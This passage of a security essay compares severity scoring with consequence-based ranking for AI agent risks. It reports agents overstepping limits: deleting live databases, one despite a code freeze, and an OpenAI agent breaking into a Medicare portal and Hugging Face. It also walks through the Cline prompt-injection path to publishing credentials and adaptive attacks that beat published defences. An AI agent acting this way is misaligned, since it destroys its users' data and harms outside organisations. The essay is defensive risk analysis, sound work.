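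The score also depended on whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, a question that people in the survey by Wunder and colleagues answered inconsistently. The scorers answered that it does. If they had said it doesn't, the version 3.1 equation would have given 8.2, which is only High.

A more ordinary flaw better supports severity scoring. Kanban, a package used by the command-line version of the open-source coding agent Cline, runs a server on the developer's computer. The server didn't check which website was connecting to it. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* explains that any website the developer visited could therefore read the agent's chat messages and send instructions to running agents, which could let an attacker run code on the machine.

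Web programmers made this kind of mistake long before AI agents existed, and the remedy is to add the missing check. A map of the agent's reach would correctly show that it can run code, but a team would probably mark the local server as usable only by the developer and miss the way in. Someone would have to find the flaw and publish it, which is what the vulnerability system is for. GitLab's entry describes what an attacker could do, not an actual attack, so this danger was found in time.

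### A low rating for the Cline release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to sort issues, the problem reports people file on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent read each issue's title and could run commands. On 1 January, the security researcher Adnan Khan reported to Cline that an attacker could use the agent to get the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Khan followed up by email and direct message without success, then published the findings in *Clinejection* on 9 February.

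Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But the company deleted the wrong token for npm, a site from which developers download software, and left the exposed one active, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). On 17 February somebody used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate program. That version stayed up for about eight hours. The security firm StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Khan thinks the attacker probably got in through the agent but can't be certain.

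The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low, which *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* calls suspicious. The rating describes the actual effects fairly well, since users got a harmless program they hadn't asked for. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish malware. The rating is low because the attacker showed restraint, which a company can't count on next time.

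This isn't entirely the fault of severity scoring. Base scores are meant to reflect a reasonable worst case, so a careful analyst would probably have scored Khan's January report much higher. Nobody at Cline dealt with the report, so neither ranking could have helped.

Cline's agent could reach further than its GitHub permissions showed. They let it read the code and write to issues but not change a release. However, every automated job in the project shared a cache, a store of saved files. The job that published nightly test versions loaded files from that cache and held the publishing credentials. Those credentials could also publish normal versions, so, like PocketOS's token, they allowed more than their purpose suggested.

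A team that started from the agent and looked up its permissions could easily have stopped there. Starting from the outcome, the path is fairly short:

malicious release ← publishing credentials ← nightly job ← shared cache ← any automated job, including the agent

The shared cache is the hard part to map. Khan calls this GitHub feature "often misunderstood", and a team that didn't know about it would not have drawn an arrow for it.

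Khan recommended taking away the agent's ability to run commands, keeping caches out of jobs with publishing credentials, and using separate credentials for nightly versions. Keeping caches out of those jobs is the best example of a safeguard at a choke point, because it would also work if an attacker took over another job. In December or January, these safeguards would have prevented the theft of the token. By February, only cancelling the right token would have helped. Cline had removed the agent and the caches by 17 February, but the attacker already had the token.

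### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to Australia's parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files there.

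OpenAI told the agency in September that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, although iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* later reported that it had accessed credentials.

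Some researchers doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. But according to the documents released in November, the agency's security staff confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September. Both accounts could be right if the guest entrance was open on purpose but the server behind it let guests do more than it should have.

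The Services Australia incident supports severity scoring fairly well, because the cause was probably an ordinary server flaw and the remedy was to repair it. The public descriptions are too vague to give a definite score. CVSS version 3.1 would give 6.5 (Medium) if an analyst counted only the small losses that OpenAI described, or 9.8 if the flaw let an attacker take complete control of the server. Ranking by consequence might have left the portal near the bottom of the list, because it was a public site for statistics.

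The answer is different for OpenAI, because the flaw was in somebody else's server and would never have appeared on OpenAI's own list of flaws to fix. But the agent's reach apparently included any website it could contact, and OpenAI could have listed "our agent breaks into somebody else's system" as a possible outcome in advance. It could have limited the agent to approved sites for that task, or used a program outside the model to block anything except ordinary page requests.

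A patch would have protected this one portal, but the agent had already moved between targets. Martin also says that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, linked other attacks to the same groups of agents. The agents used real attack techniques on several sites during routine data retrieval. OpenAI could not realistically wait for all those sites to fix their flaws.

In a separate case in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to eCommerceNews Australia, they used a previously unknown flaw, so it had no severity score. An expert quoted by Scimex said the danger came from the sequence in which the agent found a flaw, obtained credentials and moved through several systems.

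The Medicare incident also shows how hard it is to define an incident's consequences. If OpenAI's account is right, the agent did little damage to data. But the incident led to a government taskforce, strengthened the case for new AI laws, and prompted the prime minister's department (PM&C) to conduct its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. If OpenAI's list of unacceptable outcomes had covered only stolen records and broken systems, it would have missed most of these consequences.

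### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Binance says the attackers had spent months getting into its systems. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool among the steps.

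Accounts differ on how much the AI mattered. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames staff who had AI write their code. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, sees the hijacked tool as the only new element and thinks the other steps needed no AI. Most of what outsiders know comes from Binance, which has an interest in making the attack sound difficult.

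The disagreement affects which safeguard should have come first. Restricting the AI tool would have stopped the theft if the attackers couldn't have got the same access any other way, but would have delayed them by only a few days if the tool just saved them time. A severity score wouldn't settle this, since the reported steps are mostly deception and tampering.

Ranking by consequence would certainly have put the theft of customers' money first, but anyone who has run an exchange would have done so too. It would have been more useful to find a safeguard that holds in either case, such as a limit on how much can leave the exchange before separate staff approve it on separate machines. Binance may well have had something like this, in which case the important question is how the attackers got past it. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn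 heist* that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials after the theft. These are sensible repairs after any break-in, so we can't learn much from them about the AI tool.

### Keeping score

| Case | Severity score or rating | Better guide beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Nothing to score | Reachable consequence |
| PocketOS | Nothing to score | Reachable consequence, if somebody had checked the token |
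| EchoLeak | 9.3, published after the fix | Severity for Microsoft; reachable consequence for its customers |
| Cline release | Low, published two days after the release | Reachable consequence, if somebody knew about the cache |
| Medicare portal | 6.5 to 9.8, by estimate | Severity for the portal's owner; reachable consequence for OpenAI |
| Binance | Unclear | Unclear |

Reachable consequence does better than vulnerability severity in the tally, but the tally is weak evidence because it depends on which cases are in the table. Adding a few dozen flaws like the one in Kanban would reverse the result.

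The table is also too generous, because it counts flagging a danger as a success, and a ranking also has to put dangers in order. A company that listed every disaster it could think of would have flagged all six cases without knowing which to address first. To say that PocketOS would have ranked its risks correctly, we'd need to know what else was on its list and how many safeguards it could put in place, but the public accounts describe only the disaster that happened.

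### Hindsight

After an agent deletes a database, it seems obvious that somebody should have predicted it. One way to correct for this hindsight bias is to consider only what people knew beforehand.

A ranking made before the Replit incident could have taken the code freeze into account, because Lemkin declared it before the agent broke it. The outcome at PocketOS was also foreseeable, because by April 2026 Replit's accident had been public for nine months, along with the advice to keep development and live databases apart. The path to that outcome was harder to foresee, because PocketOS had a separate staging environment and might reasonably have believed that it had already dealt with the problem.

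The Cline incident is the best evidence that someone can find these paths in advance. Khan worked out what the agent could reach and described the route to the publishing credentials 47 days before anyone misused them. But Khan specialises in attacks on this kind of system and had written a tool for them. An ordinary engineer might have seen that the agent's permissions were modest and not looked further.

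Hindsight makes it hard to judge anything about the Binance case beyond its outcome. An attack path through the AI tool is easy to trace now that everyone knows about the tool. Before the theft, it would have been one of many internal tools, and there is no public record of how Binance ranked them.

### Cases nobody hears about

Published incidents like these are probably worse and stranger than the usual ones, and they can't show how often agents cause harm. Crane publicized the PocketOS incident in a long post, and Khan went public after he gave up on getting a reply from Cline. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing "billions" of runs, and it says it is looking at the most serious incidents first. A company that restores its database from a backup and tells no one doesn't appear in any of these records.

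Incident records also leave out successes, though not equally for the two methods. When a vendor fixes a flaw in time, the flaw usually gets a public entry with a score, as EchoLeak did. When an engineer removes an agent's permission to delete records and nothing happens, nobody publishes anything. Severity scoring therefore has a public record of dangers caught early, while limits on reach mostly get attention when they are missing.

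Conversely, harm that doesn't involve a security flaw never gets into a vulnerability database. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an entry for PocketOS that includes Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The OECD's monitor has an entry for Replit. But a security team that plans its work from published flaws would see neither incident.

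This also makes severity scores look better in tests than they should. CVSS caught 5 of the 40 flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, or 12.5%, but the test included only flaws, so an accident like PocketOS's could not count as a miss. If there had been ten such accidents in the same period, CVSS would have caught 5 of 50 harmful events, or 10%, and the published result would still be 12.5%. Nobody knows whether the real number of accidents is closer to ten or ten thousand, because no one is required to report them.

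## Where does ranking by consequence fail?

Ranking by consequence has weaknesses besides ignoring likelihood. A team can leave an outcome off its list or rely on an outdated map of what the agent can reach. Most safeguards for agents are software, so a company can't assume they will be as reliable as the physical switches and valves in a power station.

### Outcomes nobody listed

A team that works backward from a list of outcomes doesn't look for paths to outcomes that aren't on it, and people tend to list losses to their own organisation. The retailer's three outcomes cover harm to the retailer and its customers, but not its agent breaking into a stranger's website. Coker reports that the Medicare portal held non-sensitive information, so a team that judged outcomes by the value of the data would probably have left a break-in there off its list.

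Some of the damage in that case came from what happened afterwards. OpenAI learned of the June breach in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, in an email to a general mailbox. The prime minister criticised the delay and the email. A list of things the agent might do wouldn't have included a slow report by the company's own staff.

Engineers who protect power and water supplies have the same problem. The Atlantic Council's *Critical infrastructure cybersecurity prioritization* attributes this to the "improbability of determining all possible outcomes" when so much depends on single points of failure. Asking outsiders what could be lost helps a little. In the drone wargame, for example, the attackers found a hazard that the defenders had missed.

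Limits on access are a better remedy because they also protect against outcomes nobody thought of. The retailer wanted a read-only login to protect its database, but the same login would stop the agent from cancelling orders or marking unpaid ones as paid. A cap on refunds, by contrast, limits only refunds. If two safeguards address the same worst outcome, this is a reason to prefer the one that removes access. A company can go further by starting a new agent with no access, adding only what its task needs, and using the list to decide which access requests to examine most closely.

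### Maps that go out of date

An agent's reach can change in an afternoon, when an engineer adds a tool or widens a permission. A map of a substation can stay accurate for much longer, because industrial control devices often remain in service for 15 to 20 years or longer, according to Atlantic Council.

Some agents extend their own reach. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested agents that write tools, store them and reuse them. Agents built on leading models often created and reused tools with security flaws. The researchers also hid malicious code in popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and agents that took in these projects as tools consistently struggled to spot deeply buried problems. Newer models may do better, but a map of what an agent can reach won't include tools the agent has written since the map was last updated.

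These changes should all send a company back to its map:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new or updated tool | What the tool's login allows, and every path through the tool |
| A new credential, or wider permissions on an old one | Every outcome the credential could now help to cause |
| A new memory store, or one that more agents share | Who can write to it, and which agents act on what they read there |
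| A new source of text, such as a public form | Every path that starts with text from outsiders |
| A new model or new standing instructions | Every safeguard that relies on how the model behaves |
| A connection to another agent | The combined reach of both agents |
| Growth in customers, money or data | The thresholds and ratings for each outcome |
| An incident or near miss, at the company or elsewhere | The list of outcomes |

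Vendors make some of these changes without telling anyone, so the company also needs to regularly check the map against what each login really allows.

Narayanan and Nagaraj want software to do much of this. Their framework for banks scans an agent's settings on a schedule and whenever somebody changes them. Each time the agent runs, the software compares a digital fingerprint of its standing instructions with that of the approved version. If they differ, or the provider has changed the underlying model, the framework suspends the agent until it passes its tests again. For the riskiest agents, the tests require at least 500 recorded runs, and people must review at least a tenth of them. Reviewing 50 runs is reasonable for an agent that executes trades, but it is a lot for a small retailer whose provider updates the model every few weeks.

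Changing the model often won't require a new map. The retailer's map already assumes that anything the agent reads could trigger any action it can take, so a model that is easier to trick wouldn't add any arrows. A more capable model might, because it could find a way into a system that the previous model couldn't access.

People neglect to update even lists that change slowly. The Atlantic Council reports that only 14 of 56 US states and territories have sent updates to a national programme for ranking critical infrastructure since 2017. A busy engineering team is unlikely to do better with a map that changes every week. The most reliable trigger for an update is therefore one that nobody can skip. For example, the system that grants permissions could refuse any permission that isn't on the map yet.

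### Agents that can reach everything

Suppose a coding agent works on a developer's laptop, with access to the command line and the developer's own browser. It can do almost anything the developer's account can, including deleting the live database, publishing a malicious update and emailing confidential files to a stranger. The agent can reach every outcome on the company's list. The command line is on the path to nearly all of them, but the agent needs it for its work, so the company can't use the map to decide where to start.

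The company can instead rank the credentials on the laptop by the worst outcome each one makes possible.

| Credential | Worst outcome | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud token for the whole account | Live database and backups deleted | Replace it with a token for the test project |
| Token for publishing updates | Malware sent to every customer | Move it to a separate system where a second person approves each release |
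| Browser login for company email | Confidential files sent to outsiders | Give the agent its own browser with no logins |
| Password for the test database | Test data lost | Leave it alone |

A list like this could have helped PocketOS. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway, the company's cloud provider, offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and lets users grant an outside app only certain permissions. The token the agent found covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work needed. Ranking credentials would have put this token first, but only after somebody had searched every file and browser the agent could open.

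An agent can reach more than its credentials give it access to. The agent in the Medicare case apparently needed no password to run commands on the server. A company can limit which websites its agent may contact, but an agent that can open only twenty sites is much less useful for research.

### Safe tools in dangerous combinations

An agent's reach includes what it can do by combining tools, but people often still judge tools one at a time. Iyer and Suresh Babu concede that their method does this, so its risk labels miss a tool that is harmless by itself but dangerous when used after another. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* calls the unsafe interaction of safe components a central research challenge.

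*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) measured how common the problem is in ClawHub, a public registry of agent skills. The researchers examined 211,575 pairs of skills that had each passed a check individually. A program compared each pair's combined abilities with ten forbidden patterns and flagged 47,075 pairs, or about 22%. After a human checked a sample, the researchers estimated that only 18% of the flagged matches were real dangers. They project that about 4% of all the pairs are risky, and at most about 7%. A company that picked twenty of these skills at random would have 190 pairs, about eight of them risky, and could not find any of the risky pairs by examining the skills separately.

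The retailer's map already accounts for combinations, and its team avoids most of the program's false alarms by tracing back from a few outcomes.

A company can also set rules for combinations of tools while the agent is running. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes merging the policies for all of a session's tools into one set. Suppose one tool reads confidential contracts and another posts text to a public website. Separate policies might permit both calls, but a merged policy could forbid posting once the agent has opened a contract. It would probably block some harmless posts too, because software can't easily tell whether a post draws on the contract.

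### Small harms and repeated faults

An agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a similar accident that allegedly happened to a developer. A company that makes agents would be unlikely to list either loss as unacceptable. But if the company has millions of users, accidents like these could add up to more harm than the worst single accident it can imagine.

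The retailer could have this problem with refunds. Suppose its agent overpays 100 customers a day by $30 each. The daily total of $3,000 is under the $5,000 cap, and every refund looks reasonable to the accountants, but the overpayments would pass $500,000 in 167 days. The retailer should therefore set its limit for a period, such as a year, and have somebody check a random sample of refunds against the original tickets. If a fifth of the refunds are too large, a sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one.

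One fault can also repeat in many places at once. Freeman and colleagues describe a hypothetical worm that spreads between smart electricity meters and uses their built-in ability to disconnect customers. CCE's score for attack breadth covers such repetition within one company, but not across companies. If a vendor sells the same support agent to 3,000 shops and a faulty update costs each shop $20,000, the shops lose $60 million in total, but no shop's loss reaches its own limit.

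The vendor is best placed to list that outcome. It could install each update at 30 shops first, which would limit the loss to $600,000 if the fault showed up quickly. Severity scoring has an advantage when the cause is a flaw in a shared product, because everyone who uses the product can learn about the flaw from one public entry. Companies that rank by consequence usually keep their findings private.

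### Arguments over scores

The retailer gave a leak of its customers' records 40 of 70 points and a destroyed database 54. Somebody else might rate both the leak's spread and its cost as high, because every department would have to deal with it and the lawsuits could bankrupt the retailer. Neither set of ratings is clearly wrong, but the second would give the leak 54 points, the same as the destroyed database.

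Freeman and colleagues let a team combine its members' scores by taking the average, the median or some other figure, and warn it not to inflate or deflate the result. But the choice of method can itself raise or lower the score. If three people rate the leak's spread as 1 and two rate it as 5, the median is 1 and the average is 2.6. With a weight of 3, the leak gets 3 points for spread if the team uses the median and 7.8 if it uses the average.

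Iyer and Suresh Babu had two people label the risk of each tool. When the two disagreed, for example over whether changing a calendar event counts as high risk because it could move a legal deadline, the researchers always used the higher label. Choosing the higher label is sensible for deciding when an agent needs authorisation, since a label that is too high only adds a step. It works less well for a ranking, because moving one outcome up moves another down, and if a team rates everything as high, all its outcomes tie.

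People who use CVSS have much the same arguments, but in public. The curl maintainer could get a score of 9.1 corrected because anybody could see it, but nobody outside the retailer will question its 57% for a leak. Still, the retailer has only three outcomes to discuss, and it can check whether a disagreement affects what it builds. For example, a tie between the leak and the database wouldn't change its first safeguard, because the read-only login helps with both.

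### A guide for attackers

A finished map shows an attacker which login to steal and what it leads to. CCE requires a data protection plan that limits people to the information they need for their part of the work and forbids forwarding the documents or opening them on unauthorised computers. The plan also covers conclusions the team draws from the documents.

Agents also make the map harder to protect. If the retailer saves it on a shared drive, any assistant that searches company files can read it, and so can an attacker who hijacks the assistant. The map should be stored where no agent's login works. But a map that software keeps up to date has to draw on settings files that many engineers, and probably some coding agents, can open. The retailer could let software update the details of each tool and store the list of outcomes and the completed paths separately.

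Keeping the map of attack paths secret protects an agent less than it protects a substation. An attacker might ask the agent what tools it has, and AgentLens took only about 40 minutes to find the attack paths in each coding agent it tested. The paths that most need to be kept secret are those the company has found but not yet closed, and closing them quickly makes a stolen map much less useful.

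### Relief valves and software

A spring holds a boiler's relief valve shut. When the steam pushes harder than the spring, the valve opens and lets some steam out, whatever the boiler's software does. The valve can still corrode or jam, so engineers test it.

Many physical processes also give people some time to intervene. A tank may take an hour to overflow, while the agent in TechRadar's headline allegedly deleted about 466 files a second.

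Four safeguards for agents come fairly close to a relief valve, each for certain kinds of harm.

| Safeguard | Harm it limits | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups | Lost data | A disk with no connection to the network | The copy already contains the damage, or nobody has tested restoring it |
| Transfer limits | Lost money | A bank or payment company that refuses larger sums | Small losses add up, or somebody raises the limit |
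| Enforced delays | Deletions, payments and other actions that people can cancel | Software that holds every request | Nobody notices in time, or one route skips the delay |
| Separate credentials | Anything that requires the missing login | A server that checks logins correctly | The server has a flaw, or the agent finds the login |

Offline backups are the closest match, because an agent can't send a command to a disconnected disk. The other three depend on software that the agent has no permission to change, so they are much stronger than an instruction to the agent but weaker than a spring.

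The PocketOS deletion shows how a delay can fail if it doesn't cover every way of making a request. When a customer deleted a storage volume through Railway's website, Railway waited 48 hours before removing the data. But when a program sent the same request through Railway's programming interface, Railway removed the data immediately. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would also wait 48 hours.

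Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab also says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the agent's command made the customer's own backups look unavailable. TechSpot reported Crane as saying that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Customers should find out whether their own provider stores backups separately from live data before they rely on them. They also need somebody to notice a deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday.

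Safeguards like these cannot reverse a leak, so the retailer can only limit how much gets out. If its lookup tool returned at most ten customers' records an hour, an attacker would need 100 hours to reach the limit of 1,000, which would give staff four days to notice. But one address could be enough for a stalker. Some industrial plants use network links that physically carry data in only one direction. These would suit an agent that never has to send anything out, but a support agent has to answer its customers.

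The same is true of bad advice that a customer has already followed, or a break-in at another organisation. Coker quotes Ax Sharma of the security firm Manifold Security, who warns that if OpenAI can't see its own agent probing an outside system in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. Monitoring might stop a break-in early, but the agent would already be inside somebody else's system. The company could rule that out only by keeping the agent from contacting the system at all.

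## When can likelihood be left out, and how can the two rankings be combined?

A ranking by consequence gives the same rank to a disaster that could happen next week and an equally bad one that will probably never happen. Some security engineers defend this by arguing that a determined attacker keeps trying until something works. People who measure risk in dollars reply that a company can't decide what preventing a loss is worth until it knows how often the loss will happen. Whether the retailer can leave likelihood out depends mainly on what causes the harm, an attacker or a mistake, and on whether the business could survive it.

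### Attackers who keep trying

Suppose an instruction planted in a ticket gets past the agent's defences 1% of the time. If an attacker tries 500 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

A simple program could file 500 tickets in an afternoon. This is why Willison, in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade". He was criticising an article in The Economist that held up Victorian engineers as a model for AI companies. The Victorians made their structures stronger than necessary because they couldn't rely on the quality of their iron. That works for a bridge because no attacker is looking for its weakest beam. It also works for many of the mistakes an agent makes without an attacker's involvement. A check that catches 99% of misread refund requests would save the retailer a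 lot of money, as long as the agent doesn't keep retrying.

Real attempts aren't independent. Five hundred copies of a ticket that failed once may all fail for the same reason. But attackers can also learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more dangerous than the formula assumes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to failures, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences rely on wording, one by marking off parts of the text so that the model keeps to the user's request, and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. They let through as few as 1% of the attacks in AgentDojo's fixed set, but more than 95% when a program kept rewriting the attacks and building on the versions that worked best.

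More than 500 people also took part in a contest to break the defences. Together, they succeeded every time on a selected set of problems, while the program succeeded 69% of the time. Stacking several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

So a 1% failure rate in a laboratory is weak evidence of what a determined attacker would achieve, though some agents may not face one. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power, and in some tests the attacking program had access to the filter's suspicion score for each attempt. They still recommend filters as a limited defence because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences try either to detect hostile text or to keep the model from obeying it. None limits the agent's permissions, which an attacker can't change by rewording a ticket.

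Newer models may resist attacks much better, but small tests can't show whether they resist well enough. The three newer models in Owiredu-Ashley's study took no harmful action in 200 episodes. That result is statistically consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker making 500 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The result is also consistent with a rate of one in 10,000, which would give the same attacker only about a 5% chance of any success.

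### If entry were certain

CCE assumes that the adversary is already inside. Peterson objects that if this were true no matter what a company did, preventive controls could not make a break-in less likely, and there would be no reason to buy more of them. Peterson thinks a company can make a break-in unlikely but never impossible, so after some basic security, the next step is often to reduce the consequence. But Peterson would spend each dollar or hour wherever it reduces risk the most.

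The assumption is easier to defend as a way of comparing outcomes that share an entrance. For each outcome an attacker might cause:

expected loss = chance of getting in × chance of then causing the outcome × size of the loss

An attacker could pursue any of the retailer's three outcomes through the same ticket form. The chance of getting in is the same for all three and doesn't affect their order, so the retailer can leave it out of the ranking without assuming that it's 100%.

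The second factor is harder to leave out. Thieves can spend a false refund and sell customer records, but they gain little from destroying the database unless they want ransom or revenge. The retailer also has to put the chance of an attacker getting in back into the calculation when it compares the agent with something unrelated, such as a warehouse sprinkler system.

Peterson quotes Bochman as saying that critical infrastructure providers will be targeted, and that "if you are targeted, you will be compromised." Foreign intelligence services may not target a small online shop. But an instruction planted on a public web page can reach any agent that reads the page, so an attacker could attack the shop without having heard of it.

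### Putting a price on the risk

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating security risks in money. It insists on both factors:

risk = loss event frequency × loss magnitude

The frequency depends on how often somebody or something threatens to cause the loss, and on the chance that such an event does cause it. In FAIR, "vulnerability" means that chance, not a specific flaw in a system.

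The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* uses an agent's reach to estimate the magnitude of a loss. If an agent can read 500,000 personal records and a breach costs $150 per record, the loss is $75 million. At the same cost per record, a leak of all 400,000 of the retailer's customer records would cost $60 million. That could bankrupt the retailer, so a FAIR analyst might rank the leak as equal to the destruction of the database, although CCE's formula gave the leak 57% and the destruction 77%.

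The frequency is harder to estimate, and the article's main example gets it wrong. In the example, an agent checks the security of 500 suppliers a day and emails them about problems. One check in 200 produces an email that reads like a legal threat or blackmail. The article puts this at 2.5 bad emails a week and the loss at $6 million to $12 million a year. But those rates give 2.5 bad emails a day, or about 910 a year. At the article's lowest estimate of $50,000 per incident, they would cost about $46 million a year.

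Neither estimate of the annual loss, $6 million or $46 million, is very believable, since most suppliers would probably just complain. The article still sensibly recommends having a person send each email and separating the step that reads outside material from the step that writes to suppliers. Together these safeguards cost $80,000, which is well worth spending at either estimate. A rough estimate is good enough when a safeguard costs far less than the loss, but it doesn't help when the two are close.

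The FAIR Institute also partly agrees with CCE. It puts the chance that a targeted prompt injection succeeds close to 1 if an agent has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two and nobody checks its actions. The remaining uncertainty is how often somebody will try.

### When the two orders differ

Suppose a company faces two risks. One would cost $50 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year, so its expected loss is $50,000 a year. The other would cost $200,000 and has a 50% chance, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. Ranking by consequence puts the $50 million risk first, while ranking by expected loss puts it second.

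The two rankings disagree here because the larger loss is 250 times bigger but 500 times rarer. They agree when the first factor is greater than the second. If the larger loss were only 100 times rarer, with a 0.5% chance, it would cost $250,000 a year on average and come first in both rankings. Leaving out likelihood is therefore fairly safe when outcomes differ enormously in size but not in likelihood. It is much less safe when a list mixes rare disasters with everyday mistakes, which can be thousands of times more likely.

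The company can count how often the $200,000 loss has happened, but it has probably never seen the rarer one. If the true chance of the rarer loss is between 0.01% and 1%, its average cost is between $5,000 and $500,000 a year, so the company can't tell which loss costs more on average. Ranking by consequence avoids having to guess that chance, but it treats the two losses as equally likely, which the company knows is wrong.

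Comparing the costs of safeguards can show which to buy first without a better estimate of likelihood. Suppose separate backups cost $2,000 a year and would prevent 90% of the expected $50,000 loss from a disaster, or $45,000. Hiring somebody to review refunds costs $40,000 and would prevent half of the expected $100,000 loss from refunds, or $50,000. The backups save $22.50 for each dollar spent, and the reviewer saves $1.25. Even if the disaster were ten times less likely than estimated, the backups would still be the better purchase. Peterson's test of risk reduction per dollar can therefore rank a safeguard against a rare disaster first even when the disaster ranks second by expected loss.

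### Losses a company can't survive

Average losses are a good guide for an insurer that covers thousands of companies, but less so for a company worth $30 million, because a single $50 million loss would put it out of business before its losses could average out.

Economists often allow for this by looking at the proportion of its wealth that somebody loses, so that going from $50 million to $5 million counts as much as going from $5 million to $500,000. One version of the calculation uses the natural logarithm:

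weight = chance of the loss × ln(assets before ÷ assets after)

For a company with $55 million, the two losses have these weights:

- the $50 million loss: 0.001 × ln(55 ÷ 5) = 0.0024
- the $200,000 loss: 0.5 × ln(55 ÷ 54.8) = 0.0018

The rare disaster now comes first. For a company with $500 million, the weights are about 0.0001 and 0.0002, so the frequent loss comes first, as it does with simple averages. Two companies can therefore be right to rank the same two risks in opposite orders.

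For a company with $50 million or less, the formula gives the disaster an infinite weight however unlikely it is. A company that followed the formula literally would spend everything it had on preventing ruin. Bankruptcy isn't infinitely bad, and a company needs some way to leave out far-fetched causes such as a meteorite. A sensible test is whether anybody can describe a working path to the outcome, much as CCE excludes events that nobody could cause through computers. An agent whose login can delete both the database and the backups clearly has such a path.

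These calculations leave out harm to outsiders unless somebody adds it. If a leak costs customers more than the retailer is worth, the owners can lose only the business, and the customers bear the rest of the loss.

### EPSS adds likelihood to patching

For published flaws, a company can look up the estimated likelihood of exploitation within 30 days in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead of guessing it. Each estimate comes with a percentile. GitHub (2024) gives the example of a flaw with a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile, which means 95% of other flaws are less likely to be exploited.

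Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the current version, which was released in June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws. The company tested how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1. The new version scored 0.633 and the previous one 0.514 on the same data. Empirical Security builds the model, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it rightly notes that the alternative of fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more means fixing over half of all published flaws.

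A team that puts off a patch also can't assume that attackers will lose interest in the flaw. In *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, Jacobs (2025) reported evidence of attackers exploiting around 12,000 flaws every month. Only about 4,000 new ones came out in an average month that year, so most of the exploited flaws must have been older.

An EPSS score estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited anywhere in the world, not at one particular company. Like a CVSS base score, it ignores what the affected system does, and a tool without a flaw gets no score. EPSS therefore adds likelihood to severity scoring but doesn't measure consequence.

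### SSVC asks about the mission

CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised CVSS in 2018 and released an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the next year. SSVC replaces the score with a decision tree, so nobody has to choose weights or add up points. The analyst answers a few questions about a flaw and follows the branches to a decision.

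CISA (2022) published a version for US governments and critical infrastructure. Its first three questions are about the flaw: whether attackers are exploiting it or someone has published a way to exploit it, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control of the faulty component. The last question is about the consequences for mission and well-being. The answer is high if an essential function depends directly on the component, or if a compromise could do irreversible harm such as killing several people. It is low if the effects on both the mission and the public would be minimal.

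| Exploitation | Can attackers automate it? | Control | Low mission impact | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None known | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track |
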